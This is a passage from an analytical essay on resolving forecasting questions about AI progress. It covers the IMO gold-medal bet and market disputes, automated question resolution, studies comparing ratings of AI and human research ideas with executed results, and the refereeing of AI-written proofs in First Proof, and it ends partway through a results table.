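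Manifold's market on the bet was to resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, which made YES easier to reach than NO. One trader objected that models released late in 2025 would have seen the problems in training, and that nobody could be more than 80% confident how the two men would judge such a case. Traders also argued over whether a new model's score on the 2024 problems would count, until Christiano replied on Manifold that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Manifold had also opened a sweepstakes version of the market but closed it because the criteria were "not really good enough".

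Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted a long statement about how he would rule, which Manifold displayed with the market. The AI had to solve each day's problems within 4.5 hours. If its developers didn't disclose the running time and wouldn't clarify it, and the design seemed to benefit from a lot of computation, he would assume the AI had exceeded the limit. The developers could not change the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full-length attempts and report the best. The AI could generate many candidate proofs, but had to choose one itself for grading.

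Christiano expected companies to grade their own proofs and planned to accept the result if it looked "defensible". He did not want to quibble over whether a proof deserved six points or seven. If the grading was seriously in doubt, he would resolve the question to his own probability that the answers would have earned a gold medal.

### Who graded the proofs

In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported 35 points out of 42, with complete solutions to the first five problems and no points for the sixth. Their models worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limits.

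OpenAI organized its own grading. According to its announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, three former IMO medalists graded each proof independently, and the scores became final once they all agreed. Google DeepMind submitted its proofs to the IMO's coordinators, the officials who mark the students' work. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the IMO had invited OpenAI to take part in a version using Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. OpenAI declined because it was working on natural language, and Brown said nobody had approached it about a natural-language option.

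The threshold for gold was exactly 35, so losing one point on any of the five proofs would have reduced the result to a silver medal. A commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* raised this possibility and found it "murky" that the company had in effect awarded the medal to itself. The unanimity of OpenAI's graders offers limited reassurance, since they had to agree before a score became final. The announcement did not give their initial scores, which would have shown how far they agreed independently.

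On the other hand, a proof is one of the easier kinds of research to check, and OpenAI published its proofs. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* considers the score mostly trustworthy, because someone would probably have spotted a mistake serious enough to lose points. But the proofs were hard to read. The computer scientist Ernest Davis compared them to an informal talk by an unpracticed speaker, and thought DeepMind's could go into a textbook with little editing. Graders can more easily disagree about whether a step is complete when the writing is unclear.

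The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that a team of students could do far better than usual if its leader gave them several days, rewrote the problems, supplied hints, submitted only the best of six answers or quietly withdrew when none was good enough. He therefore declined to comment on self-reported AI results whose methods had not been disclosed in advance. Christiano's rules had covered several of these points, including time, rewording and repeated attempts, but they did not address quiet withdrawals and explicitly allowed a hundred companies to make separate attempts. That is reasonable for a bet on whether any AI can win gold, but a win under those rules would show little about how reliably a particular system would do so.

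### How the markets treated the same result

Traders on the main Manifold market put the chance of a gold medal at 45% at one point in July. After OpenAI's announcement, the market stood at 93%, according to a comment under Christiano's original post. Other markets on the same event set different conditions.

The mathematics entry in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved YES. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* was stricter. Its creator required public access both to limit how much information about the contest could reach the model and to exclude systems that existed only inside a company. Both winning systems were unreleased, so neither seems to have met that condition.

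Polymarket's contract drew $1 million in trading from 929 traders, according to Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, a record of the contract's trades. The first sentence of the rules said the contract would resolve to yes if "any AI gets a gold medal". The rules then listed two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, a competition funded by the trading firm XTX Markets. Neither lab had won either prize, and "No" cost 99.9 cents in the last recorded trades.

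| Market | What had to happen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on the bet | Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledges success | Price rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement |
| Manifold, on several Olympiads | An AI wins gold by the end of 2025 | YES |
| Polymarket | Either prize source demonstrates that an AI has won | "No" at 99.9 cents in the last trades |

Kalshi's *IMOAI*, the terms of a similar contract, also required a win in one of the two prize competitions. Both platforms thus made real-money bets depend on the kind of obstacle Yudkowsky complained about in 2021. Even without the prize requirement, a literal reader could defend Polymarket's price, since the AI systems were never contestants and Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* described their medals as unofficial. But anyone who bought "Yes" after reading only the headline had a different question in mind from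 the one in the contract's terms.

Polymarket reused almost the same wording for 2026. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* records trades of "Yes" at 82 cents. Those traders may have expected someone to win one of the prizes, or overlooked the condition.

The outcome of the bet was mixed. An AI had won gold, which Yudkowsky had thought more likely than Christiano had, but neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem. Christiano had given an AI only a 4% chance of solving it, and had written in 2022 that a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his views in the same direction as a solution to it would, but by less.

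*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a private wager on the same event with simpler terms. The bet used the criteria of a Metaculus question without its open-source condition, and had a named adjudicator in case the two sides disagreed. This works for two people who trust the same judge, but the thousands of strangers on a platform may not.

### Whether dancing is a performance

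In February 2026, Polymarket and Kalshi both had contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. She danced on stage, and traders argued over whether that was a performance. Some of the facts were uncertain in the Olympiad case, but here the traders could all watch the event.

On Polymarket, traders disputed the initial answer of yes, and the final decision was still pending when Fortune (2026) reported on the case. Polymarket eventually ruled that she had performed, while Kalshi avoided the question and in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). A trader who held "Yes" on Kalshi complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator, and sought $3,700.

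The dispute was about what "perform" means, so more evidence would not have helped. Either platform could have settled this case by defining the word in advance, for instance by requiring her to sing, but that definition might not have worked for a guest who mimed or spoke. Kalshi's refund was a compromise between traders who each had a reasonable reading, and those who had guessed the majority's reading won nothing.

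### Precise criteria and relevant criteria

Question writers can avoid many disputes by choosing something easy to measure. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question and recommends asking instead for the country's score in a future edition of the *Freedom in the World* report. Staff could easily look up that score, but it measures political rights and civil liberties, and a country could lose points without being close to collapse.

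Precise criteria can also make the answer depend on an irrelevant detail. A question on whether Congress will pass a particular bill is easy to resolve, but the answer is no even if Congress passes the same provisions in another bill. A question about any bill "such as" that one is closer to what people want to know, but the resolver must decide how similar the other bill has to be. The open-source condition in the Olympiad contracts had the same weakness as naming a particular bill.

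Precision doesn't prevent manipulation either. Polymarket offers five-minute contracts on the price of bitcoin, which settle mechanically. *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (Heid, 2026) describes a working paper that examined about 16,000 of them. The researchers found bursts of buying or selling on the exchange Binance in the last seconds before contracts settled. They estimated that the contracts' design had shifted about $1.28 million from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders over two months. Because the contracts settled on the price alone, with no discretion for a resolver, traders had a reason to influence it.

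The gold medal was a precise criterion with limited meaning. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that earlier results had already suggested a score like DeepMind's was possible. Models released before the contest could sometimes solve one of its medium-difficulty problems. The selection of problems also helped. A commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* calculated that, for the first time in 20 years, five of the six were rated 25 or lower on a difficulty scale. Christiano had expected that in 10% to 20% of years an AI could win gold without solving the kinds of problem he considered hardest for machines.

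Whether an AI can find original ideas in mathematics might be a more relevant question, but only a judge could resolve it. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether an open problem counts as solved. In his statement, Christiano set exact rules for what he could foresee and left the rest to his own judgment. He could also resolve to a probability, so that one disputed point would not flip the answer from no to yes, but that probability still depended on his opinion of how a jury would have voted.

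### A standing council of experts

The AI Forecasting Resolution Council, launched as a trial in 2019, tried to make relevant questions usable by having volunteer AI researchers rule on them for any forecasting project. An organization called Parallel Forecast managed the requests.

The council was meant for four kinds of question that ordinary criteria handle badly. One kind is the counterfactual question, which asks what would happen if somebody tried something. For example, a forecaster in 2000 might have predicted that by 2020 an AI could learn to play Othello at a superhuman level just by playing itself. The necessary methods existed by 2020, but the prediction would count as false on a literal reading if nobody had built the system. Experts could rule on whether an attempt would have succeeded.

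Similarity questions arise when researchers abandon one benchmark for another and someone has to compare results across the two. Other questions depend on a term that a short definition can't make precise, such as "hard-coded domain knowledge". In a valuation question, forecasters predict an expert's opinion, such as how plausible a given evaluator will find a research agenda in three years.

The resolution council doesn't seem to have become an established institution. In 2023, writers of AI questions still treated one as something a platform would first have to set up, and none of the Olympiad markets above relied on one.

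Council members with relevant knowledge and no money at stake should make fewer errors than anonymous token holders. But if members disagree about what makes a research agenda plausible, the verdict still depends on who sits on the council, so forecasters would also need to predict its membership.

People have nevertheless used expert opinion to settle large bets. *Open Thread 446* describes one in which its author won $250,000. The bet was on whether new evidence would shift polls of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, toward the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak. The superforecasters still favored a natural origin at about the same rate as two years earlier. The poll showed expert opinion clearly enough to settle the bet, even if the bettors still disagreed about where the virus came from.

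### Questions that AI systems write and resolve

AI systems can now do much of the work of writing and resolving questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, gave AI agents 2,500 news articles and company forecasts as starting material. The agents searched the web and wrote 14,073 questions. Other agents rated each question on quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it later. The team kept only questions with the top rating on all three counts and removed duplicates, which left 1,499.

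Three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro then resolved the questions. The 131 questions (8.7%) on which they failed to agree went to a fourth agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5. Two of the three had identical instructions but still disagreed with each other on 70 questions. Each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on 100 to 102. Some of the disagreement therefore came from chance variation between runs and some from the wording of the instructions.

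To measure errors, an expert forecaster resolved a random 100 questions by hand, at an average of 13 minutes each. The expert annulled three because the permitted sources had not published the data. The AI resolver got four of the 100 wrong, with two incorrect answers and two questions that it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, a standard way of handling small samples:

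share of questions needing annulment = (3 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 3.9%

resolver error rate = (4 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 4.9%

The 95% intervals run from 1.1% to 8.4% and from 1.6% to 9.8%. Bosse and colleagues compare the first figure favorably with Metaculus, which has annulled about 8% of its questions. The comparison is weak because 8% lies inside that figure's interval and the two sets of questions differ. The agents' questions all resolved within about three months, and the filters rejected most of the candidates. The questions were mainly about policy, markets, court cases and international affairs, where official sources often record the outcome. The 4% rate may not apply to questions about whether an AI system has done important research.

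A separate group of expert forecasters rejected 12 of 149 questions, or 8.1%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. That is about twice the estimated annulment rate, perhaps because events never expose the problem in many unclear questions. The single expert who supplied the gold labels may also have been more willing than others to give an answer. No held-out grader resolved the same 100 questions to check this.

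The Gemini agents on their own would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. They tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. An automated resolver can therefore give a clear answer to a question that a careful human would decline to answer.

### Whether traders can price in disputes

If only about one question in 20 ends in a dispute, traders may be able to allow for it. Suppose that the event has probability p, that a dispute occurs with probability d, and that disputes end in a yes with probability q. The fair price of a contract that pays $1 is then

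price = (1 − d) × p + d × q

With p = 90%, d = 5% and q = 50%, the price is 88 cents, only two cents too low. Someone with small positions in hundreds of markets would win some disputes and lose others, so most of the effect would cancel out. Defenders of prediction markets add that people accept similar risks in other transactions.

This reply works less well for unlikely events. If p is 1%, the same formula gives a price of about 3.5 cents, most of which reflects the chance of a surprising ruling. A reader who takes the price as the event's probability would overestimate it more than threefold. Traders also don't know d or q, and news about a resolver's views can move the price even when the event's likelihood hasn't changed.

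Disputes also interfere with arbitrage, which normally keeps prices on different platforms in line. If "Yes" costs 70 cents on one platform and "No" costs 20 cents on another, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and collect $1 as long as the platforms rule the same way. If they rule differently, the trader might collect on both contracts or on neither. In the worst case, where a split always means collecting on neither, a 10% chance of a split reduces the expected profit from 10 cents to zero. In the Cardi B case, somebody holding "Yes" on Kalshi and "No" on Polymarket would have lost the Polymarket stake and received only a refund from Kalshi.

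The average rate of disputes is also a poor guide to any particular market. Disputes are most common in markets on contested events and loosely defined achievements, where an independent probability is most useful. Elections with an undisputed winner rarely need a ruling. The Manifold trader who doubted that anyone could predict Yudkowsky's and Christiano's judgment had repeatedly wanted to bet but decided against it. A market loses information when people who know about the event don't bet because they can't predict how the resolver will rule.

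Pricing in occasional disputes therefore protects traders with many positions better than it protects readers who want to know about one event. When an AI question has loose criteria, the platform can make the price more useful to readers by also reporting how likely traders think a disputed ruling is, or by running a second market on a stricter version of the question.

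## Rating research ideas, and testing the ratings by doing the research

A rating of a research proposal is partly a forecast, because the grader has to guess whether the experiments will work and whether the question is worth asking. Most of these forecasts are never tested, because carrying out a proposal can take months. A group at Stanford University collected ratings of research ideas and then paid other researchers to carry out the ideas, which let the group compare opinions from before and after the work.

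### The Stanford comparison of human and AI ideas

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Forty-nine of them wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas. Some did both, but nobody reviewed their own. All the ideas were about prompting, the design of instructions for language models, because such projects need little hardware. Each writer chose one of seven topics, such as social bias or factual accuracy, and an AI system produced an idea on the same topic, because otherwise a preference for certain topics could have looked like a difference in quality.

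The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, to look up related papers and generate 4,000 short ideas per topic. It discarded the roughly 95% that were near-duplicates and ranked the rest by repeatedly comparing pairs and choosing the better one. Reviewers saw 49 of its top-ranked ideas and a second set of 49 that Si picked by hand from its output. The two sets shared 17 ideas.

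Every proposal followed the same template, from a problem statement to a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them all in one style, and Si checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

The reviewers wrote 298 blind reviews, with two to four for each idea. They gave scores from 1 to 10, with these averages:

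| | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas were rated more novel, and the difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The differences in feasibility could easily be due to chance.

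The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Most writers thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI system made thousands of attempts and submitted the ideas it ranked highest.

Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with their scores for feasibility (0.10). An idea could therefore score well overall even if reviewers doubted it was feasible.

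### How far the reviewers agreed

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split the reviewers of each idea into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half agreed about which were good and which were bad. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for papers on language models at ICLR 2024. Unlike conference reviewers, the reviewers of these ideas had no experimental results to read and had to imagine them.

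Si and colleagues also tested five AI judges against the reviewers' average scores. The best, the same Claude ranker that had selected the AI ideas, agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time, and the worst agreed 43.3% of the time. Neither the best AI judge nor the human reviewers did much better than chance at predicting what other reviewers would think. The gap between them amounts to about two ideas, since the test covered only about 65.

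### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports on 43 of these ideas, 19 from humans and 24 from the AI system, that researchers turned into finished projects. The researchers named their preferred topics and were each given a random idea from one of those topics, so they could not choose the most promising idea. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote it up as a four-page paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews using a similar form.

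| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every criterion, significantly more than the human ideas did. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four criteria, but with so few projects, that lead could be chance. The AI ideas' larger drop is stronger evidence than the final scores. The new reviewers may have been stricter, but strictness alone would have lowered both groups' scores.

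Some of the difference probably comes from which ideas were in the sample. In the first study, AI ideas led by about 0.4 points on expected effectiveness, but among the 43 completed projects they led by 1.17. By chance, the sample contained AI ideas with unusually high ratings and human ideas with unusually low ones, so new graders would probably have narrowed the gap anyway. Even if chance explains the whole excess of about 0.75 points, that still leaves the AI ideas falling about 1.1 points more than the human ideas.

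The reviewers' comments suggest why. When they read the proposals, many assumed the experiments would succeed. One wrote that an AI-generated idea would deserve a place at any conference, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once there were results, almost all reviewers discussed them. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned. The AI system had also proposed work that was too expensive. In six projects, the researchers replaced a planned evaluation by people, such as native speakers of several languages, with automatic scoring. Excluding those six projects from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

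The early ratings also predicted poorly how individual ideas would score after execution. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. Noise in both sets of ratings explains part of this. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.3, as in conference review, averages of three and four reviewers have reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.63. Even if both groups were judging the same quality, their averages would correlate at only √(0.56 × 0.63), or about 0.6. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.3, and 24 AI ideas are too few to rule that out.

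The follow-up therefore leaves open how useful a proposal's rating is, but it does show that reviewers gave the AI proposals credit for results that the experiments did not produce. They did so mostly because they lacked information. A longer discussion of the proposals could have supplied only part of it, because a careful reader can spot a missing comparison in a plan but needs an experiment to learn that the method does not work.

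### Whether researchers repeat their own ratings

A researcher may also rate the same idea differently a few weeks later. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested this at Duke University in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. The latest version, from March 2026, covers 63 researchers from six departments, who gave 7,938 ratings in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. In each wave they rated six AI ideas and one control idea, taken from a recent paper close to their own field. They gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated eight qualities, such as originality and clarity. The control idea was the same in both waves, but the researchers did not know any idea would return.

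Test-retest reliability for the overall score was 0.586 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.76), so about 41% of the variation in the control ideas' scores came from differences between rating occasions. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise. Agreement between the waves was lower for clarity (weighted kappa 0.28) than for originality (0.60).

Each researcher rated only one idea twice, so these figures mix consistency in how generously researchers score with consistency in how they rank ideas. A researcher who scores generously both times raises the coefficient, even if they would rank several ideas differently the second time.

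The control ideas' average score rose by 0.44 points between waves. Zhang and colleagues call this drift, but the rise is not statistically significant (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01) and becomes so only under some methods of removing outliers. The study provides much better evidence that individual ratings fluctuate than that standards moved in one direction. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change in how much weight the researchers gave to each quality.

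### How drift can look like progress

Even a small shift in standards can distort a comparison between two versions of an AI system. Suppose researchers give a system's ideas an average of 5.0 in January. The developers tune the system, and in March the same researchers give its new ideas 5.6, an apparent gain of 0.6. But the researchers also rated an unchanged control idea both times, and its score rose from 6.0 to 6.5. If they became equally generous toward all ideas, the real gain is

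corrected gain = (5.6 − 5.0) − (6.5 − 6.0) = 0.1

Without the control, the developers would have credited their tuning with the full 0.6. If the researchers had become stricter instead, a real improvement could have looked like a failure.

Zhang and colleagues used the first-wave ratings to adjust an AI judge so that its scores, and the weights it gave to the eight qualities, matched the researchers' own. The adjusted judge then selected six ideas for each researcher from the same pool of 100. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the control ideas had also risen by 0.44. Subtracting that rise left a change of about −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero.

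They conclude that tuning an AI system to a single snapshot of opinion produces only temporary gains. But the tuning may never have achieved much. On average, 2.8 of the six ideas were the same in both waves, which left little room for improvement. If the researchers' priorities were stable, the weights the judge had learned should also have stayed valid. Among ideas that appeared in only one wave, the raw gain was 0.57 and the corrected gain was 0.12, again indistinguishable from zero.

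The correction is imprecise. The 95% interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the whole raw gain of 0.29 could have been real. In a separate group of 24 researchers who saw all seven ideas twice, ratings rose by only 0.13, which could also be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future study could include ideas from an untuned system in the second wave to help separate the effect of tuning from a change in standards. Using several control ideas per researcher would also make the correction more precise, but it would lengthen the survey.

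### Predicting which of two ideas will work

Another approach is to grade people's predictions against experimental results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described pairs of methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety rules, and asked which method in each pair would do better on a set of at least three benchmarks, or standard tests. The correct answer was the method that did better on most of the benchmarks, according to results in published papers.

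Establishing this ground truth still required some judgment. Language models extracted the results, and students checked them against the papers. The most common mistake was over whether a higher or lower score was better. For example, a high attack success rate is good in a paper that proposes an attack but bad in one that proposes a defense. Over four rounds of checking, the share of labels that the students found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%.

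Wen and colleagues then asked 25 NLP researchers to judge 45 pairs, with five researchers on each. The majority verdict was right for 48.9% of pairs, which is about chance. The best performer on each topic reached 60.0%, but that figure overstates the experts' accuracy because Wen and colleagues identified the best performers from the same test. They also trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers, and it got 64.4%. On the full test of 1,585 pairs it got 77%, while models without this training did no better than chance.

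Individual experts agreed with the majority verdict 75.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues compare this with the agreement between NeurIPS committees, but the majority here includes the expert's own vote, so even five people each tossing a coin would agree with their majority 69% of the time on average. The experts therefore agreed only slightly more often than chance, and their agreement did not make their judgments accurate.

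The trained model judged only seven more of the 45 pairs correctly than the majority of experts did. Wen and colleagues also used it to predict whether each new idea in the Stanford follow-up, whose results were unpublished, would beat an existing method. It was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Accuracy may also be lower on unpublished work because researchers are more likely to publish methods that succeed, so published papers contain fewer of the promising failures that a funder would most like to avoid. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

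### Scoring the choice of experiments

Researchers also have to decide what to try next after each result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems do this on eight AI development tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and making models resistant to attacks. The AI under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second AI, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill should have little effect on the comparison.

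Each run allows 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip used to train AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work with the same Coder under the same limits, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They then compare how much computing the expert and the AI needed to reach the same result:

compute multiplier = expert's computing hours / AI's computing hours

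The AI and the expert rarely finish with the same score, so the multiplier is the expert's time divided by the AI's time to reach the lower of their two final scores. Whichever finished lower is counted as taking its whole budget, here 40 hours. If the AI reached the expert's final score in 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the expert reached the AI's final score in 10 hours, it is 10/40 = 0.25. The published figure is a geometric mean over runs and tasks, with an adjustment for models far from human level.

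Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, so it needed less than half as much computing as the best expert attempts. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are few tasks and results often differ greatly between them.

Nobody rates the ideas in TasteVal, so there is no disagreement between graders. The designers use their judgment earlier, when they choose the tasks and define the baseline. The baseline is the best of two or more experts, which is a harder standard than the average expert and would probably have been harder still with more experts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that future models cannot be trained on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how well the tasks represent AI research.

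The apparent rate of progress also depends on the headline measure. The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Using only final scores relative to the expert's gives a doubling time of 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

The tasks also provide a quick, reliable score after each attempt, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts in the comparison had still been able to see their scores.

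### What outcome measures leave out

TasteVal gives the researcher a problem, so it cannot reward anyone for finding an important one, a limitation Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. Wen and colleagues excluded papers that aim to understand or rethink something, because their test needs methods that compete on a benchmark. Such a test could not include a paper showing that a popular benchmark is misleading, though that paper might matter more than several methods that improve scores on the benchmark. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead uses expert preferences as the standard for judging AI safety proposals.

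A fixed time budget also favors research that produces results quickly. Suppose one line of experiments improves a model by 2% within ten hours and then stalls, while another yields no improvement for 60 hours and then improves it by 20%. In a 40-hour run, the researcher who chose the first would get the better result.

A good outcome also doesn't require much originality. The benchmark scores results, so Jaffe and Sherburn needed a judge to assess originality, and they had an AI compare 540 of the AI systems' final submissions with the existing literature. It found none with a major component that was entirely new, and the human experts' work had none either. Most successful submissions combined known methods.

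Outcomes from outside the laboratory can reflect an idea's importance, but they have their own biases. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* measures a paper's value to the field by how quickly it collects citations. This favors improvements that other researchers can adopt quickly, and a theoretical result that nobody uses for five years would rank near the bottom. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had AI systems write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. A proposal does well on that test if other people soon publish something similar, so an idea that nobody else would have had for another decade gets a low score.

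## The refereeing of AI-written proofs in First Proof

A proof is easier to grade than a research idea, because experts can check it without waiting for an experiment. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tested AI systems on three batches of unpublished problems in 2026. It asks only for proofs, since its organizers can't yet test whether a system can produce interesting conjectures. The answers are in ordinary mathematical prose, so experts have to read them. The referees mostly agreed about which arguments were correct, but the number of "solved" problems also depended on how the organizers treated gaps, partial answers and missing citations.

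### Ten problems without a grading scheme

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes ten questions that eleven mathematicians published in February 2026. The questions came from the mathematicians' own research, and they had already solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less. They had never put the answers online or presented them in a talk, so an AI system had to find a proof rather than look one up. The mathematicians posted their answers in encrypted form and released them on February 13.

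Anyone could try the questions. The mathematicians asked participants to share full transcripts of their work with AI, but they specified no formal grading scheme and said the list was not yet a benchmark. They pointed out that a question can have several valid proofs or counterexamples, so a grader can't just compare an answer with theirs. Participants discussed the solutions in an online forum and reached an informal consensus, but the batch had no official score because nobody was assigned to make a final ruling.

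According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much the AI had done on its own. OpenAI's submissions illustrate the second difficulty. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes the company as saying that it ran its model with "limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. The article describes this as strictly against the project's rules, though the organizers had not enforced any. Telling a model which attempts looked fruitful does some of the grading for it, and a referee who sees only the final proof cannot detect that help.

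### How the second batch worked

For the second batch, the organizers ran every test themselves and recruited referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the process, which ran from March to June.

Mathematicians contributed unpublished problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, they wrote down what was new about their argument and how hard they thought the problem was. One expert refereed each human solution, and some contributors revised theirs in response. The contributors also tried their problems on several leading AI models, with a 30-minute limit. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because an AI search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final set. The scores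 therefore apply to problems that other models had already failed, which are probably harder for AI than similar problems chosen at random.

Four systems took part: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call AI models many times to develop and check an answer. A team mainly from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University built ProofCouncil, and a team at UCLA built the Moonshot Harness. Both harnesses relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Momus, from Princeton, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help. The organizers accepted only publicly available models, and Harvard FAS reports that they turned down offers to test companies' internal ones.

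ProofCouncil produced nothing on one problem, which left 39 solutions. The organizers labeled them with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, to hide which system had written them. They recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, from lists that the problems' authors had suggested. Each solution went to two or three referees, depending on how intricate the editors thought it was. The referees met at Harvard on June 4 and 5. They could ask one another mathematical questions for clarification, but had to make their own judgments. They gave the most weight to correctness and also commented on novelty, writing and citations. Each solution received one of four ratings:

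- **Essentially flawless:** the only remaining objections are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** it has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** it has a flaw that needs significant work.
- **Reject:** its strategy is not clearly salvageable.

First Proof's editorial board read the referees' reports and issued one final verdict per solution. The top two ratings counted as a pass. First Proof used unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic to create the problems and grade the solutions, but not to pay the board.

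The review was only partly blind. The referees did not know which system had written a solution, but they knew that all the solutions came from AI, and the editors could see the systems' names. The referees were not fully anonymous either. One found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" among the papers a solution cited, which identifies him as Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem.

Because the same small group of referees reviewed all the solutions to a problem, comparisons between systems are more reliable than the absolute number of passes. The anonymous solutions included no human proofs, so nobody knows how a mathematician's first draft would have scored.

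### Two rules that limited the referees' discretion

Some referees asked the editors how to tell the categories apart. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge repairing any mathematical error or gap in the solution. If the referee was confident enough in the repair that nobody would need to review it, the solution needed only minor revisions; otherwise, it needed major ones.

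This test determined who passed, because the pass mark lies between minor and major revisions. It gave referees a more definite criterion than how serious a gap felt. The test could be strict. A referee thought the approach in ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 10 was correct but estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix everything, and the board ruled that the solution needed major revisions. The test still leaves referees some discretion, since a repair that a specialist considers routine may look uncertain to a mathematician from a neighboring field.

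The editors' other rule was that a comprehensible and mathematically correct solution had to receive minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations. Referees therefore could not fail a correct proof for plagiarism. The rule makes the pass count a better measure of whether the systems can prove things, but a worse measure of whether they can write publishable papers. "Minor revisions" also came to cover both proofs with a small mathematical gap and correct proofs that would need extensive rewriting.

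### The verdicts

| | Cost | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | $3,186 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
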